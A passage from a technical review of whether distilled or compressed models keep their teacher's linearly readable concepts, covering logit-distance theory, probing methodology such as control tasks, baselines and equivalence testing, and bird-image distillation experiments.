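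Mean CCA also has a weakness, because it compares hidden states and output vectors separately. Nielsen and colleagues give an example of two models with five labels. The second model's hidden states are the first's rotated 45 degrees one way, and its output vectors are the first's rotated 45 degrees the other way. Both comparisons give a perfect score of 1, but the models assign different labels to the same inputs.

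They therefore defined a second measure, d_rep, which treats hidden states and output vectors together. It builds on the matrix M from the identifiability proof. If the outputs are identical, every choice of reference label and m other labels leads to the same M, and M f′(x) equals f(x) exactly. If the outputs differ, each choice gives a different matrix and leaves some error:

d²_rep = average over all choices of E_x ‖f(x) − M f′(x)‖²

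This measure is zero exactly when the logit distance is zero, and otherwise

d_rep ≤ √(2m / (k − 1)) · d_logit / σ_min

where k is the number of labels and σ_min is the smallest singular value of any of the matrices D, meaning the least that any of them can stretch a vector. With many labels the average is impossible to compute in full. For 100 classes and 50 dimensions, each reference label has about 5 × 10²⁸ possible sets of partners, so the researchers took a random sample. The sheer number of matrices also makes it likely that one of them is nearly singular, in which case σ_min is tiny and the bound is loose.

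A small logit distance is good evidence that a student has kept its teacher's linear structure, but a large one isn't good evidence that the student has lost it. A toy student with the teacher's hidden states but output vectors twice as long is just a more confident version of the teacher. With ρ = 10 for the teacher, this student's logit distance is 14, the same as the scrambled student's, yet every probe works perfectly on the more confident student. Its d_rep is also nonzero, although its mean CCA is 1.

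### How much a small KL guarantees

KL and the logit distance are related. The squared logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence, so a student that closely matches the teacher's logits also matches its probabilities. The reverse needs an extra assumption, because a probability close to zero can change its logarithm without limit at almost no cost in KL. Nielsen and colleagues assume that neither model ever gives any label a probability below some floor τ, which must be less than 1/3. Then

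d²_logit ≤ (4(log τ)² / τ) · KL

In a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability floor can't be higher than 1/50,000, since the probabilities add up to 1. Even at that value, the factor in front of the KL divergence is 4 × 10.8² × 50,000, or about 2.3 × 10⁷. A student with a seemingly close KL divergence of 0.01 could therefore have a squared logit distance of up to 234,000, or a logit distance of about 484.

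A floor of 1/50,000 would require all tokens to be equally likely, so a realistic floor is lower and the bound is looser. With a floor of one in a billion, the factor is 1.7 × 10¹², and a KL divergence of 0.01 limits the squared logit distance to 17 billion. The floor alone gives a tighter limit of about 21 million, because each of the 50,000 log-probabilities can differ between the models by at most 20.7. The KL bound improves on this only when the divergence is below about 0.0000125.

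Even with a better proof, the factor in the bound must grow roughly as 1/τ. If a label's probability is 2τ in one model and τ in the other, its logarithm differs by 0.69 however small τ is, but the KL divergence is less than 1.4τ. Nielsen and colleagues show that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL, has the same problem.

### A guarantee for concepts

The result most relevant to probes concerns concepts directly. Suppose a linear probe with weights W and biases b reads a concept from the teacher's hidden states. Then the best linear probe on the student has an error of at most

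½ ‖A‖² · d²_logit

where the error is the KL divergence from the teacher's concept probabilities to those of the student's probe. The matrix A comes out of the proof, which has a simple idea behind it:

1. Write each of the probe's weight vectors as a combination of the teacher's output vectors, so that W = LA, where the columns of L are the output vectors. This is always possible if the output vectors span the space.
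2. The probe's scores are then Aᵀu(x) plus the biases, which is a weighted sum of the teacher's logits.
3. Apply the same weights and biases to the student's logits. This gives a linear probe on the student's hidden states, with weights L′A.
4. The scores of the two probes differ by Aᵀ(u(x) − u′(x)). The length of this vector is at most ‖A‖ times the length of u(x) − u′(x), where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any vector.
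5. The KL divergence between two softmax distributions is at most half the squared distance between their scores. Averaging over inputs gives the bound.

In the toy example, the teacher's direction for "animal" is the sum of the output vectors for cats and lynxes. In the student, those two vectors point in opposite directions and cancel, so the transferred probe's weights are all zero.

The theorem assumes that the teacher encodes the concept exactly, which is true of no real concept. But one can define the concept as whatever the teacher's probe predicts, mistakes included. The bound then limits how far a student's probe must depart from the teacher's, however accurate the teacher's probe is.

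In one distillation experiment on bird images with 33 concept values, Nielsen and colleagues trained a student to match the teacher's logits and measured a logit distance of 34. At that distance, the bound on the probe's error is 578‖A‖². A probe that gives all 33 values the same probability has an error of at most ln 33, or about 3.5, so the bound guarantees better than uniform guessing only if ‖A‖ is below about 0.078.

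Whether a probe meets this condition depends on the scale of the teacher's logits. If the logit vector has a length of about 500, weights with ‖A‖ = 0.01 can produce scores of 5, enough for a confident prediction. If its length is 50, scores of that size need ‖A‖ to be at least 0.1, and the guarantee is vacuous. For the student trained with KL in the same experiment, the logit distance was 373, which lowers the threshold to about 0.007.

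The bound describes the worst case, so a student may still keep the concept when the bound guarantees nothing. In that experiment, though, the students trained with KL lost nearly all of the teacher's linearly readable concepts.

### Students narrower than their teachers

Many students have shorter hidden states than their teachers, and in that case some logit error is unavoidable. All of a model's logits are linear functions of its hidden state, so a student of width m′ can only vary its logits in m′ directions. Let μ₁, μ₂ and so on be the average squared sizes of the teacher's logits along their main directions, from largest to smallest. Nielsen and colleagues proved that, for m′ < m,

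d²_logit ≥ μ_{m′+1} + … + μ_m

A student of width m′ matches the teacher's logits best by reproducing the teacher's m′ strongest directions and losing the rest, much as principal component analysis does. If a teacher of width 4 has directions with values of 100, 50, 4 and 1, a student of width 2 has a squared logit distance of at least 5, the sum of the two values it drops. For a student of width 1, the minimum is 55. Sarkar and Deka's narrowest student had a width of 128 and its teacher 1,024, so even the best possible match to the teacher's logits would lose 896 directions.

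This is a lower limit on the total error, and it doesn't show which concepts are affected. But losing weak directions adds the least error, and the concept theorem also gives its weakest guarantee for them. A probe needs large weights to get a confident score from a direction in which the teacher's logits barely vary. A concept along the direction of size 1 needs weights ten times as large as one along the direction of size 100, which makes the theorem's upper limit on its error a hundred times larger. So even a student trained on the logit distance may lose a concept that had little influence on the teacher's logits.

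### Where the theory applies

All these results concern the last hidden state, but most probes of language models use earlier ones. Sarkar and Deka's French probe, for example, used layer 12 of 24. At earlier layers, even identical outputs don't guarantee matching representations, because the remaining layers can compute the same answer from differently arranged information. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

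The theory also requires the teacher and student to have the same labels. Quantized and pruned language models usually meet this requirement because they keep the original's vocabulary, but a student with a different tokenizer does not.

The requirement of more labels than dimensions is easy for language models to meet but hard for many image classifiers. A classifier with 10 classes and a 512-dimensional hidden state has output vectors whose differences span at most 9 dimensions. The outputs don't constrain the other 503 dimensions, so a student could match every logit exactly without encoding anything the teacher encodes there.

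The largest gap in the argument is that the theorems don't imply that a student trained with KL will scramble its hidden states, only that a low loss wouldn't prevent it. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found linearly similar hidden states in networks trained with cross-entropy, and suggest that something else, such as the early phase of training, may push networks towards the same arrangement. If so, a distilled student may keep its teacher's concepts for reasons unrelated to how well it matches the outputs. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

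### The objection that unlikely labels are noise

There is a reasonable case for giving unlikely labels little weight, as KL does. After "The capital of France is", a language model gives tens of thousands of tokens tiny probabilities, and whether one of them gets 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹ may be only an accident of training. The logit distance gives such differences as much weight as differences among the tokens that could actually come next. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that it may lead a student to learn noisy behaviour when the teacher's unlikely labels carry no meaningful structure.

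A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 computes all its logits from the same 4,096 numbers, its hidden state. Even the logits of tokens with almost no chance of coming next depend on that state, so they carry information about it that the logits of the few likely tokens can't supply. In the toy example, the only sign in the outputs that the student had scrambled its concepts was in labels with a probability below 1 in 20,000.

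The better loss therefore depends on what the student is for. A developer who only wants good text has little reason to copy the teacher's logits for absurd continuations, especially in a narrow student that can't match everything. A developer who plans to rely on probes has a reason to accept some noise. Current practice favours the first aim. The recipe in *Quantization-Aware Healing* stores only the teacher's 100 highest logits for each prediction, which discards most of the logits needed to compute the logit distance. It is also unclear how well the logit distance would work at scale, since Nielsen and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data and images and left language models to future work.

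### Matching hidden states instead

A developer could also train the student to match the teacher's hidden states directly. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, argues that this is the wrong target. If one layer's hidden states rotate and the next layer's weights rotate back to compensate, every number in the hidden state changes and the model computes exactly the same outputs. The individual coordinates therefore have no meaning of their own. A loss that compares them number by number penalizes a harmless rotation, and in a test on layer 12 of a small Qwen2.5 model it rose from zero to about 700,000. (In real transformers the compensation is only approximate for most rotations, because of the normalization steps between layers.)

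Han then tried a better comparison, centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale. He took a deliberately corrupted language model and restored its hidden states until their CKA with the original's was about 0.99 at every layer. The model's perplexity was still 100 to 10,000 times worse than the original's, and its top prediction almost never matched. When he instead trained the model to match the original's output probabilities, its perplexity came within about 1% of the original's and the top predictions agreed 98% of the time, although the hidden states were no better aligned than before.

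Han's conclusion that distillation should target outputs is consistent with the argument from logit distance, although the two appear opposed. His restored model resembles the five-label example, where hidden states and output vectors each matched up to a rotation but no longer fitted each other. His second experiment matched outputs without aligning the hidden states, which the theory of Nielsen and colleagues allows.

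Han wants to preserve capability, which he defines as whatever can be measured from the outputs, such as perplexity, so a student could count as a complete success even if every probe failed on it. His results are also hard to translate into probe scores because he measures similarity with CKA. A refit probe keeps its accuracy under any invertible linear map of the hidden state, but CKA changes if one axis is stretched. CKA also gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so a concept that lies along a low-variance direction could be lost even when the CKA score is 0.99.

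He found that matching outputs restored the model only on the kind of text that the training corpus covered, and this limit applies to both approaches. The logit distance is likewise an average over some distribution of inputs, so a small value measured on English text does not guarantee that a probe will work on Swahili text.

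## The case that probe scores show too little

Both views so far rely on probe scores to show what a model's hidden states contain. Critics of probing doubt that the scores show this reliably, because a score also depends on the probe, the labelled texts and how the experimenter compares the two models.

Sarkar and Deka's French probe scored only half a percentage point lower on the narrowest student than on the teacher, a difference of four texts out of 800. A program that only counted common words such as "est" and "dans" would probably score about as well without using either model. The apparent preservation may therefore show little more than that both models' hidden states contain some information about the input words.

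### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may score well because the hidden states encode the concept or because the probe learned to infer the concept from other information. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model that computes 1,024 numbers per word at each layer, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it occurs. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognizing the word from the hidden state and memorizing its tag.

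They call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

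All four probes did equally well on the real tags. But the large neural network memorized random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The ordinary linear probe also got 71.2% of the random tags right, so restricting a probe to linear functions doesn't stop it from memorizing. Making the probes smaller reduced memorization with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was then the most popular precaution, did not reliably reduce it.

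Wang and colleagues still use selectivity to measure whether a concept is linearly readable, with a separate control task for each of their 12 concepts. When a concept depends on two or three adjacent tokens, the control task assigns one random value to the whole pair or triple.

Some recent papers use a weaker control that shuffles the labels among examples. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions scored 10.6% when trained on shuffled labels, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A score near chance was inevitable because shuffling left no pattern connecting the inputs to the labels. This control can reveal a faulty evaluation, but not whether a probe exploits word identity.

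The random labels should therefore vary with whatever shortcut the experimenter suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

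*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) found that a probe's accuracy on random tags depends partly on the network being probed, whereas the reasoning behind control tasks assumes it comes from the probe alone. A linear probe got 48.8% of random tags right on GPT-2 but only 35.8% on a GPT-2 with random weights. When the probe was a small neural network, the scores were 69.6% and 45.7%. A control score therefore also reflects how clearly the hidden states show which word they came from. If compression makes words harder to identify, selectivity (accuracy on the concept minus accuracy on random tags) can rise even though the concept has become no easier to read. Reporting both accuracies is safer than reporting only the difference.

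### Strong probes or simple ones

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes altogether. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a concept label T and a hidden state R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. No probe's average log loss can be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the hidden state carries about the label. The best probe gives the closest bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore see no real choice between "the hidden states encode the concept" and "the probe learned the task", because a probe can't extract information that isn't there. They also see no reason to penalize memorization,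 since knowing a language includes knowing many facts about individual words.

Pimentel and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of their argument. If every sentence produces different hidden states, a perfect probe could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. By the same reasoning, a badly damaged compressed model would keep every concept as long as different texts still produced different hidden states. Mutual information is therefore too lenient a test of whether compression preserves concepts. The original and compressed models can still differ in how easy a concept is to extract, but Pimentel and colleagues leave measuring that to others.

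The type of probe matters. In the toy example, the scrambled student has cats and lynxes on opposite sides of the origin. A linear probe for "animal" does no better than chance on it, but a small neural network could learn to separate the four groups perfectly. Something similar happens in real models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. On one task, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoning at high effort, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.64 and a neural network 0.76. But when the probes predicted success rates instead, high reasoning effort hurt the neural networks more than the linear probes.

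If a linear probe fails on a compressed model, a nonlinear one is worth trying. If the nonlinear probe succeeds, the information has survived in another form. If it also fails, the concept may be gone, or the probe may have had too few examples to find it.

### Measuring how hard the concept is to learn

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction as the length of a message. Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. One version, called online coding, works like this:

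1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without using a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on these labels.
3. Alice encodes the next block of labels with the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat until Bob has everything.

The total length, over S blocks that end at labels t₁ to t_S, is

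L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_{θ_i}(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their hidden states)

where θ_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels. Suppose that probes on two models both end up with 99% accuracy on 3,200 texts, half of them French. On the original model the probe needs only 100 texts to get there, and on the compressed model it needs 1,600. If it merely guesses until then, each early label costs one bit and each later one about 0.08. The message is about 350 bits long for the original model and 1,730 for the compressed one, although the final accuracies are identical.

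Voita and Titov also use a variational version, which counts the cost of sending the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ_i log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i)

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution that training produces. The first term is large when a probe needs many precise weights.

In their tests on ELMo, both versions gave similar results and were more reliable than accuracy. On the word vectors below ELMo's first layer, a neural-network probe scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the online code was longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173. Accuracy also ranked ELMo's two upper layers differently depending on the random seed. The scores were 97.48% and 97.31% with one seed, and 97.38% and 97.48% with another. The two layers' code lengths were well separated for every seed.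 That consistency would be useful for comparing compressed models, whose accuracies often differ by similarly small amounts.

A short code shows only that the labels follow an easy pattern in the hidden states, and that pattern may not be the concept. If the French texts in a dataset were all shorter than the others, a probe that detected length would also produce a short code.

### Concepts that the words give away

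The simplest check for such shortcuts is a classifier that uses only the input text. A common choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give rare words more weight. In *From Encoding to Generation*, this classifier predicted the right emotion 54.6% of the time. A probe on the model's word vectors, before any layer had processed them, got 54.5%, and the best probe got 63.6%. The model's layers therefore added about nine percentage points.

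The choice of baseline greatly affects the retained fraction. If a compressed version of that model scored 59.1%, it would retain 49.1 / 53.6, or 0.92, of the original's score measured from chance, but 4.5 / 9.0, or 0.50, measured from the text-only classifier. Because the text is the same for both models, a strong text-only score can't create a false difference between them, but it can hide the loss of most of what the layers contributed.

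How much probes add over baselines varies widely. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a sentiment probe reached an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for TF-IDF, because sentiment depends on combinations of words such as "not bad". For sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user), *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that probes beat TF-IDF by 0.03–0.08 AUC on a Llama model but only 0.01–0.03 on a Gemma model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that using hidden states to predict whether an answer was correct improved on the best prompt-based baseline by at most about three percentage points, and this improvement was within the noise.

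Probe results can depend on when the experimenter reads the hidden states. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes predicting whether a model would decide to intervene were only modestly better than TF-IDF before the model had reasoned but substantially better afterwards, so only the later hidden states would make a good test of compression.

A text-only baseline can also be too weak. The TF-IDF classifier for toxicity in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* improved from 0.836 to 0.904 AUC when the number of labelled texts rose from 500 to about 5,000, so a fair baseline needs as many labels as the probe. Tsatsos tried single words, adjacent word pairs, short character sequences and prompt length as text-only inputs, and used the best one (character sequences) as the baseline.

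Another check is to probe an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced the layers above them with untrained ones. A linear probe still got 96.3% of the part-of-speech tags right, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on the two trained layers. When Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, including its word vectors, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. The ELMo version is the better baseline for compression, because many compressed models inherit their word vectors from the original, and a probe may score well with little else.

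Part of speech is a poor test for this reason. Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual BERT model with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT gave better estimates for part of speech in only five of 11 languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, it was better in every language, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty. In Turkish, BERT seemed to contain 0.13 bits less information about part of speech than fastText, which is impossible in theory. They attribute this result to training the probes on limited data. Even a strong probe can therefore underestimate what a model encodes.

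### Labels that coincide with something else

A probe can score well by detecting how researchers collected the examples. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, took deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems from three different benchmarks. (Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation of an observation.) A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The researchers then removed from the hidden states everything they could linearly predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

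Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only the format of the problems. The experiment doesn't establish this, because each type of reasoning came from exactly one benchmark. Removing the benchmark's identity also removes the average difference between the types, so the probe's accuracy would have collapsed even if the model encoded the types perfectly. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy was uninterpretable, because a compressed model that had lost everything except the format would have scored 100% too. To separate reasoning type from format, the researchers would have needed examples of every type in the same format, and no statistical correction can replace them.

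When a shortcut is hard to identify in advance, the experimenter can test the probe on data from a new source. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) probed seven models for the proficiency of language learners, using essays from nine collections in seven languages. Probes were scored on their agreement with human ratings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On held-out essays from the same collections, the probes averaged 0.587, compared with 0.446 for a baseline that used only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words. On collections they had not seen, the probes averaged 0.379 and the baseline 0.336, so the probes lost most of their advantage.

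Probes used as monitors have the same difficulty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. An auditor who tests a compressed model only on short prompts could miss such a failure in either the original or the compressed model.

A probe's poor score on new data doesn't prove that the model lacks a general concept. Several directions in the hidden states may predict the labels in the training texts, and the probe may have learned one that works only for those texts. If the probe fails on new data for both the original and compressed models, the experimenter also learns nothing about what compression changed.

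### Errors that come from comparing two models

Suppose an original model has a width of 4,096, its student has a width of 512, and the experimenter trains a yes-or-no probe on each with the same 2,000 texts. A flat boundary can split n points in d dimensions in every possible way if n ≤ d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). The probe on the original can therefore fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. By a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965, the probe on the student can perfectly fit fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ of the possible labellings.

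Held-out texts remove the most obvious effect, because a probe that has only memorized its training texts will do no better than chance on new ones. But width also affects held-out scores. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained their probes on about 4,800 essays, and their results for three sizes of the Qwen3 embedding model show how much can depend on the kind of linear probe:

| Model | Width | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
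|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1,024 | 0.624 | 0.626 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2,560 | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 0.531 | 0.683 |

These are averages over layers on held-out essays from the same collections. If the smallest model were a compressed version of the largest, the logistic regression scores would imply that compression had weakened the concept, while the linear regression scores would imply that it had strengthened it. The researchers note the unusually poor result for linear regression but don't explain it. A likely cause is that the width was close to the number of training essays. In ordinary linear regression on normally distributed inputs, fitting the weights multiplies the expected squared error by (n − 1)/(n − d − 1), where n is the number of training essays and d is the width. That factor is about 1.3 at a width of 1,024, 2.1 at 2,560 and 6.5 at 4,096.

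An experimenter can reduce both models' hidden states to the same number of dimensions before probing them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used principal component analysis to reduce 10,752 numbers per example to 128, which kept only 52.7% of the variance. A concept that lies along a direction with little variance could be lost in this step. Training the probes on several times as many examples as the wider model's hidden state has dimensions avoids the problem, but labels are expensive.

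Even at equal widths, regularization can favour one model. Most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. If compression shrinks a concept's direction to a tenth of its former size, a refit probe needs weights ten times as large to make the same predictions, and the usual squared penalty becomes a hundred times as large. The probe may then fit worse even though no information has been lost, since an invertible linear map connects the two models' activations. Choosing the penalty strength separately for each model, by cross-validation on the training examples, largely solves this.

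The choice of layer causes a similar bias. *Why2Speak* warns that picking the layer with the best score on the test data makes a concept look more readable than it is. This bias grows with the number of layers. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% at every layer of both models, and each measurement has an independent random error of about two percentage points. The best of 40 layers in the original would then score about 84.3% on average, and the best of 12 in the student about 83.3%. The student would seem to have lost a point only because it has fewer layers. In practice, the errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, which makes the bias smaller. The remedy in *Why2Speak*, which Tsatsos also used, is to choose the layer using only the training examples.

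Scores near the maximum also leave little room for a difference to appear. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), hidden states raised the AUC of an error detector by 0.0289 on multiple-choice questions for a Qwen model, but by only 0.0016 on a task where the detector was already close to perfect. For the same reason, a very easy concept can't show much difference between an original and a compressed model. The French probe's retained fraction is 0.99, but its error rate nearly doubled, from 0.6% to 1.1%. Training with fewer labels can lower scores that are too close to the maximum. The emotion probe got 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion and 63.6% with 320.

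### When "no significant drop" is not enough

Papers on compression often report that a score did not drop significantly, as if this showed that nothing had changed. But a significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no real difference, and with few test examples, even a large measured drop would not be surprising.

Suppose a probe scores 90% on the original model and 87% on the compressed one. With 200 test texts, and treating the two scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −3.2 to 9.2 percentage points, so the drop isn't significant, but the true loss could be as large as nine points. With 5,000 texts, the interval runs from 1.8 to 4.2 points. The drop is now significant, but we can be fairly sure it is smaller than five points. The smaller experiment would support a claim of "no significant drop", although the larger one gives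 much better evidence that the concept survived.

Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that there is a meaningful difference and requires evidence against it. The experimenter decides in advance how large a difference would matter, such as five points, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. If only a loss would matter, the experimenter need only show that the drop is below five points, which statisticians call non-inferiority. By this standard, the 5,000-text experiment succeeds and the 200-text experiment is inconclusive. Testing both probes on the same texts and analysing the results in pairs usually narrows the interval.

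*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* shows that a strict threshold can change a conclusion. Hidden states improved error detection in all four main comparisons, with every confidence interval above zero, but only one interval lay entirely above the paper's stricter threshold of 0.02.

Choosing the margin still takes judgement, because a five-point loss may be harmless to a linguist studying syntax but unacceptable to a company that monitors millions of conversations.

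### Whether the probe's contribution cancels out

Nikoulina and colleagues knew of most of these criticisms when they probed their pruned models. They replied that they needed to know only whether one hidden state contains more linguistic information than another, not how much each contains. They used the same kind of probe on hidden states of the same width, so they argued that any difference in scores must come from the hidden states.

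As a rough model, suppose a probe's score is the sum of what the hidden states make available, c, and what the probe contributes, b. The difference between the original model (1) and the compressed model (2) is then

s₁ − s₂ = (c₁ − c₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

The reply works if b₁ = b₂. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that this equality can fail even within one model. ELMo's two upper layers have the same width, and the same linear probe scored 97.2% on the first and 96.6% on the second. On random tags it scored 71.2% and 65.2%. The second layer is therefore 0.6 points worse in accuracy but 5.4 points better in selectivity, which is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe could recognize individual words more easily at the first layer and relied more on word identity there.

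The comparison may also have understated the damage from pruning. Nikoulina and colleagues present evidence that a probe can compensate for damaged hidden states. If the probe did so here, it contributed more to the scores of the pruned models than to the original's.

Still, the reply is strong when the widths are equal. Light quantization changes the hidden states so little that the probe's contribution should hardly change. Nikoulina and colleagues also compared many levels of pruning instead of a single pair of models, and a consistent decline is hard to attribute to the probe. They cite Zhang and colleagues (2020), who found that ordinary probes and description length showed the same trends across models trained on different amounts of text.

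The reply fails for a narrower student because the two probes have different capacities. A linear probe for 45 tags has 46,125 weights and biases at a width of 1,024 and 5,805 at a width of 128. The smaller probe can memorize fewer words, which lowers its score on concepts that depend on word identity. It also overfits less when labels are scarce, which raises its score. An experimenter can't tell in advance which effect will be larger, so they have to measure the probe's contribution on both models.

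### The minimum for a claim of preservation

Anyone who claims that a concept survived compression should be able to show at least the following:

1. On the original model, the probe clearly beats a text-only classifier trained on the same labels and a probe on a network with trained word vectors but random layers above them. The better of these two baselines should replace chance in the retained fraction.
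2. The experimenter has run a control task on both models, with random labels that follow the likeliest shortcut, and reports the control scores themselves.
3. Both probes had the same training examples, preferably several times as many as the larger width, and the experimenter chose each model's layer and penalty without using the test data.
4. The result also holds on texts from a new source, and the labels don't coincide with a particular dataset or format.
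5. The confidence interval for the drop lies within a margin that the experimenter fixed in advance.

Showing that compression destroyed a concept requires a nonlinear probe as well as a linear one, because a linear probe would also fail if the model still encoded the concept nonlinearly. The control task is essential for a distilled student an eighth as wide as its teacher, and matters least for light quantization, which keeps the width the same and barely changes the hidden states.

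## Whether distilled students lose concepts in experiments

Nielsen and colleagues tested their theory by distilling networks that identify bird species. All the students matched the teacher at naming the species. But a linear probe could read almost nothing else about the bird from the last hidden state of students trained by minimizing KL divergence. In students trained on the teacher's logits, the probe recovered most of what it could read from the teacher. This is strong evidence that distillation can remove a concept, though perhaps not for the reason the theorems describe.

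### Birds with altered features

The pictures came from SUB, a collection of 38,400 synthetic images of 33 bird species. In each picture the image generator had altered one feature, such as the colour of the breast or the shape of the beak. A label with 33 possible values records the altered feature, and this label was the concept. The experiment had four steps:

1. DINOv2, an image network trained beforehand, converted each picture into 768 numbers.
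2. A small teacher network reduced these to a last hidden state of 10 numbers. It learned from both the species labels and the concept labels, so that a linear probe would be able to read both.
3. Students with the same design learned to imitate the teacher's outputs for the 33 species.
4. Linear classifiers predicted the concept from the 10 numbers on about 11,500 test pictures.

The researchers trained five teachers and, for each teacher, five students with each of three losses: the KL divergence, the squared logit distance, and the sum of the absolute differences between logits. The third loss tends to make training more stable.

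| Model | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy | Retained fraction | KL from teacher | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.915 | 0.923 | – | – | – |
| Student, KL | 0.929 | 0.055 | 0.03 | 0.645 | 0.417 |
| Student, absolute logit difference | 0.922 | 0.747 | 0.80 | 0.151 | 0.993 |
| Student, squared logit distance | 0.919 | 0.724 | 0.78 | 0.173 | 0.994 |

Random guessing scores 0.03 on the concept. Measured above that baseline, the KL students kept about 3% of the teacher's score, and the logit students kept about 80%.

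The paper does not state whether the researchers refit the linear probes on each student, but the logit students' scores imply that they did. The logit losses don't favour any one invertible linear transformation of the hidden state over another, so each student would have learned its own. A probe trained on the teacher and then frozen would therefore have failed on the logit students too, but they scored above 0.7. This implies that the KL students failed even with refit probes, which is an easier test than using frozen ones.

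Even the logit students lost about a fifth of the teacher's lead, despite a mean CCA of 0.99. Their 10 numbers had to separate 33 species and 33 feature values at once, so a small error could easily move a picture across a boundary. Students trained with the squared loss were slightly closer to the teacher than those trained with the absolute loss, in both mean CCA and logit distance (32 compared with 34), but their concept score was slightly lower. Similarity scores this close together do not reliably predict which student will do better on a probe.

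### How close the KL students came

The theorems concern students whose probabilities are extremely close to the teacher's, and the KL students on SUB were not that close. Although they were trained to minimize KL divergence, their KL divergence from the teacher on test pictures was more than four times that of the students trained on absolute logit differences. KL training did a poor job of imitating this particular teacher, so the experiment can't show that concepts disappear while the KL divergence is small.

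A KL divergence of 0.645 is compatible with high species accuracy. If a student and its teacher gave identical probabilities for 92% of the pictures and confidently disagreed on the rest, the student would have to give the teacher's answer a probability of about 0.0003 on those remaining pictures for the average to reach 0.645. All the published figures come from test pictures, so KL training may have failed to match the teacher even on the training pictures, or it may have matched the teacher there and generalized badly. Stopping too early is an unlikely cause, because the researchers trained for 500 passes through the data to ensure convergence.

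A higher temperature might have helped. In 2024, Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, pointed to a result from Hinton and colleagues that KL distillation turns into logit matching when the temperature T is very high. If the logits average zero, softmax then gives each of the k labels a probability of about (1 + u_y/T)/k, and

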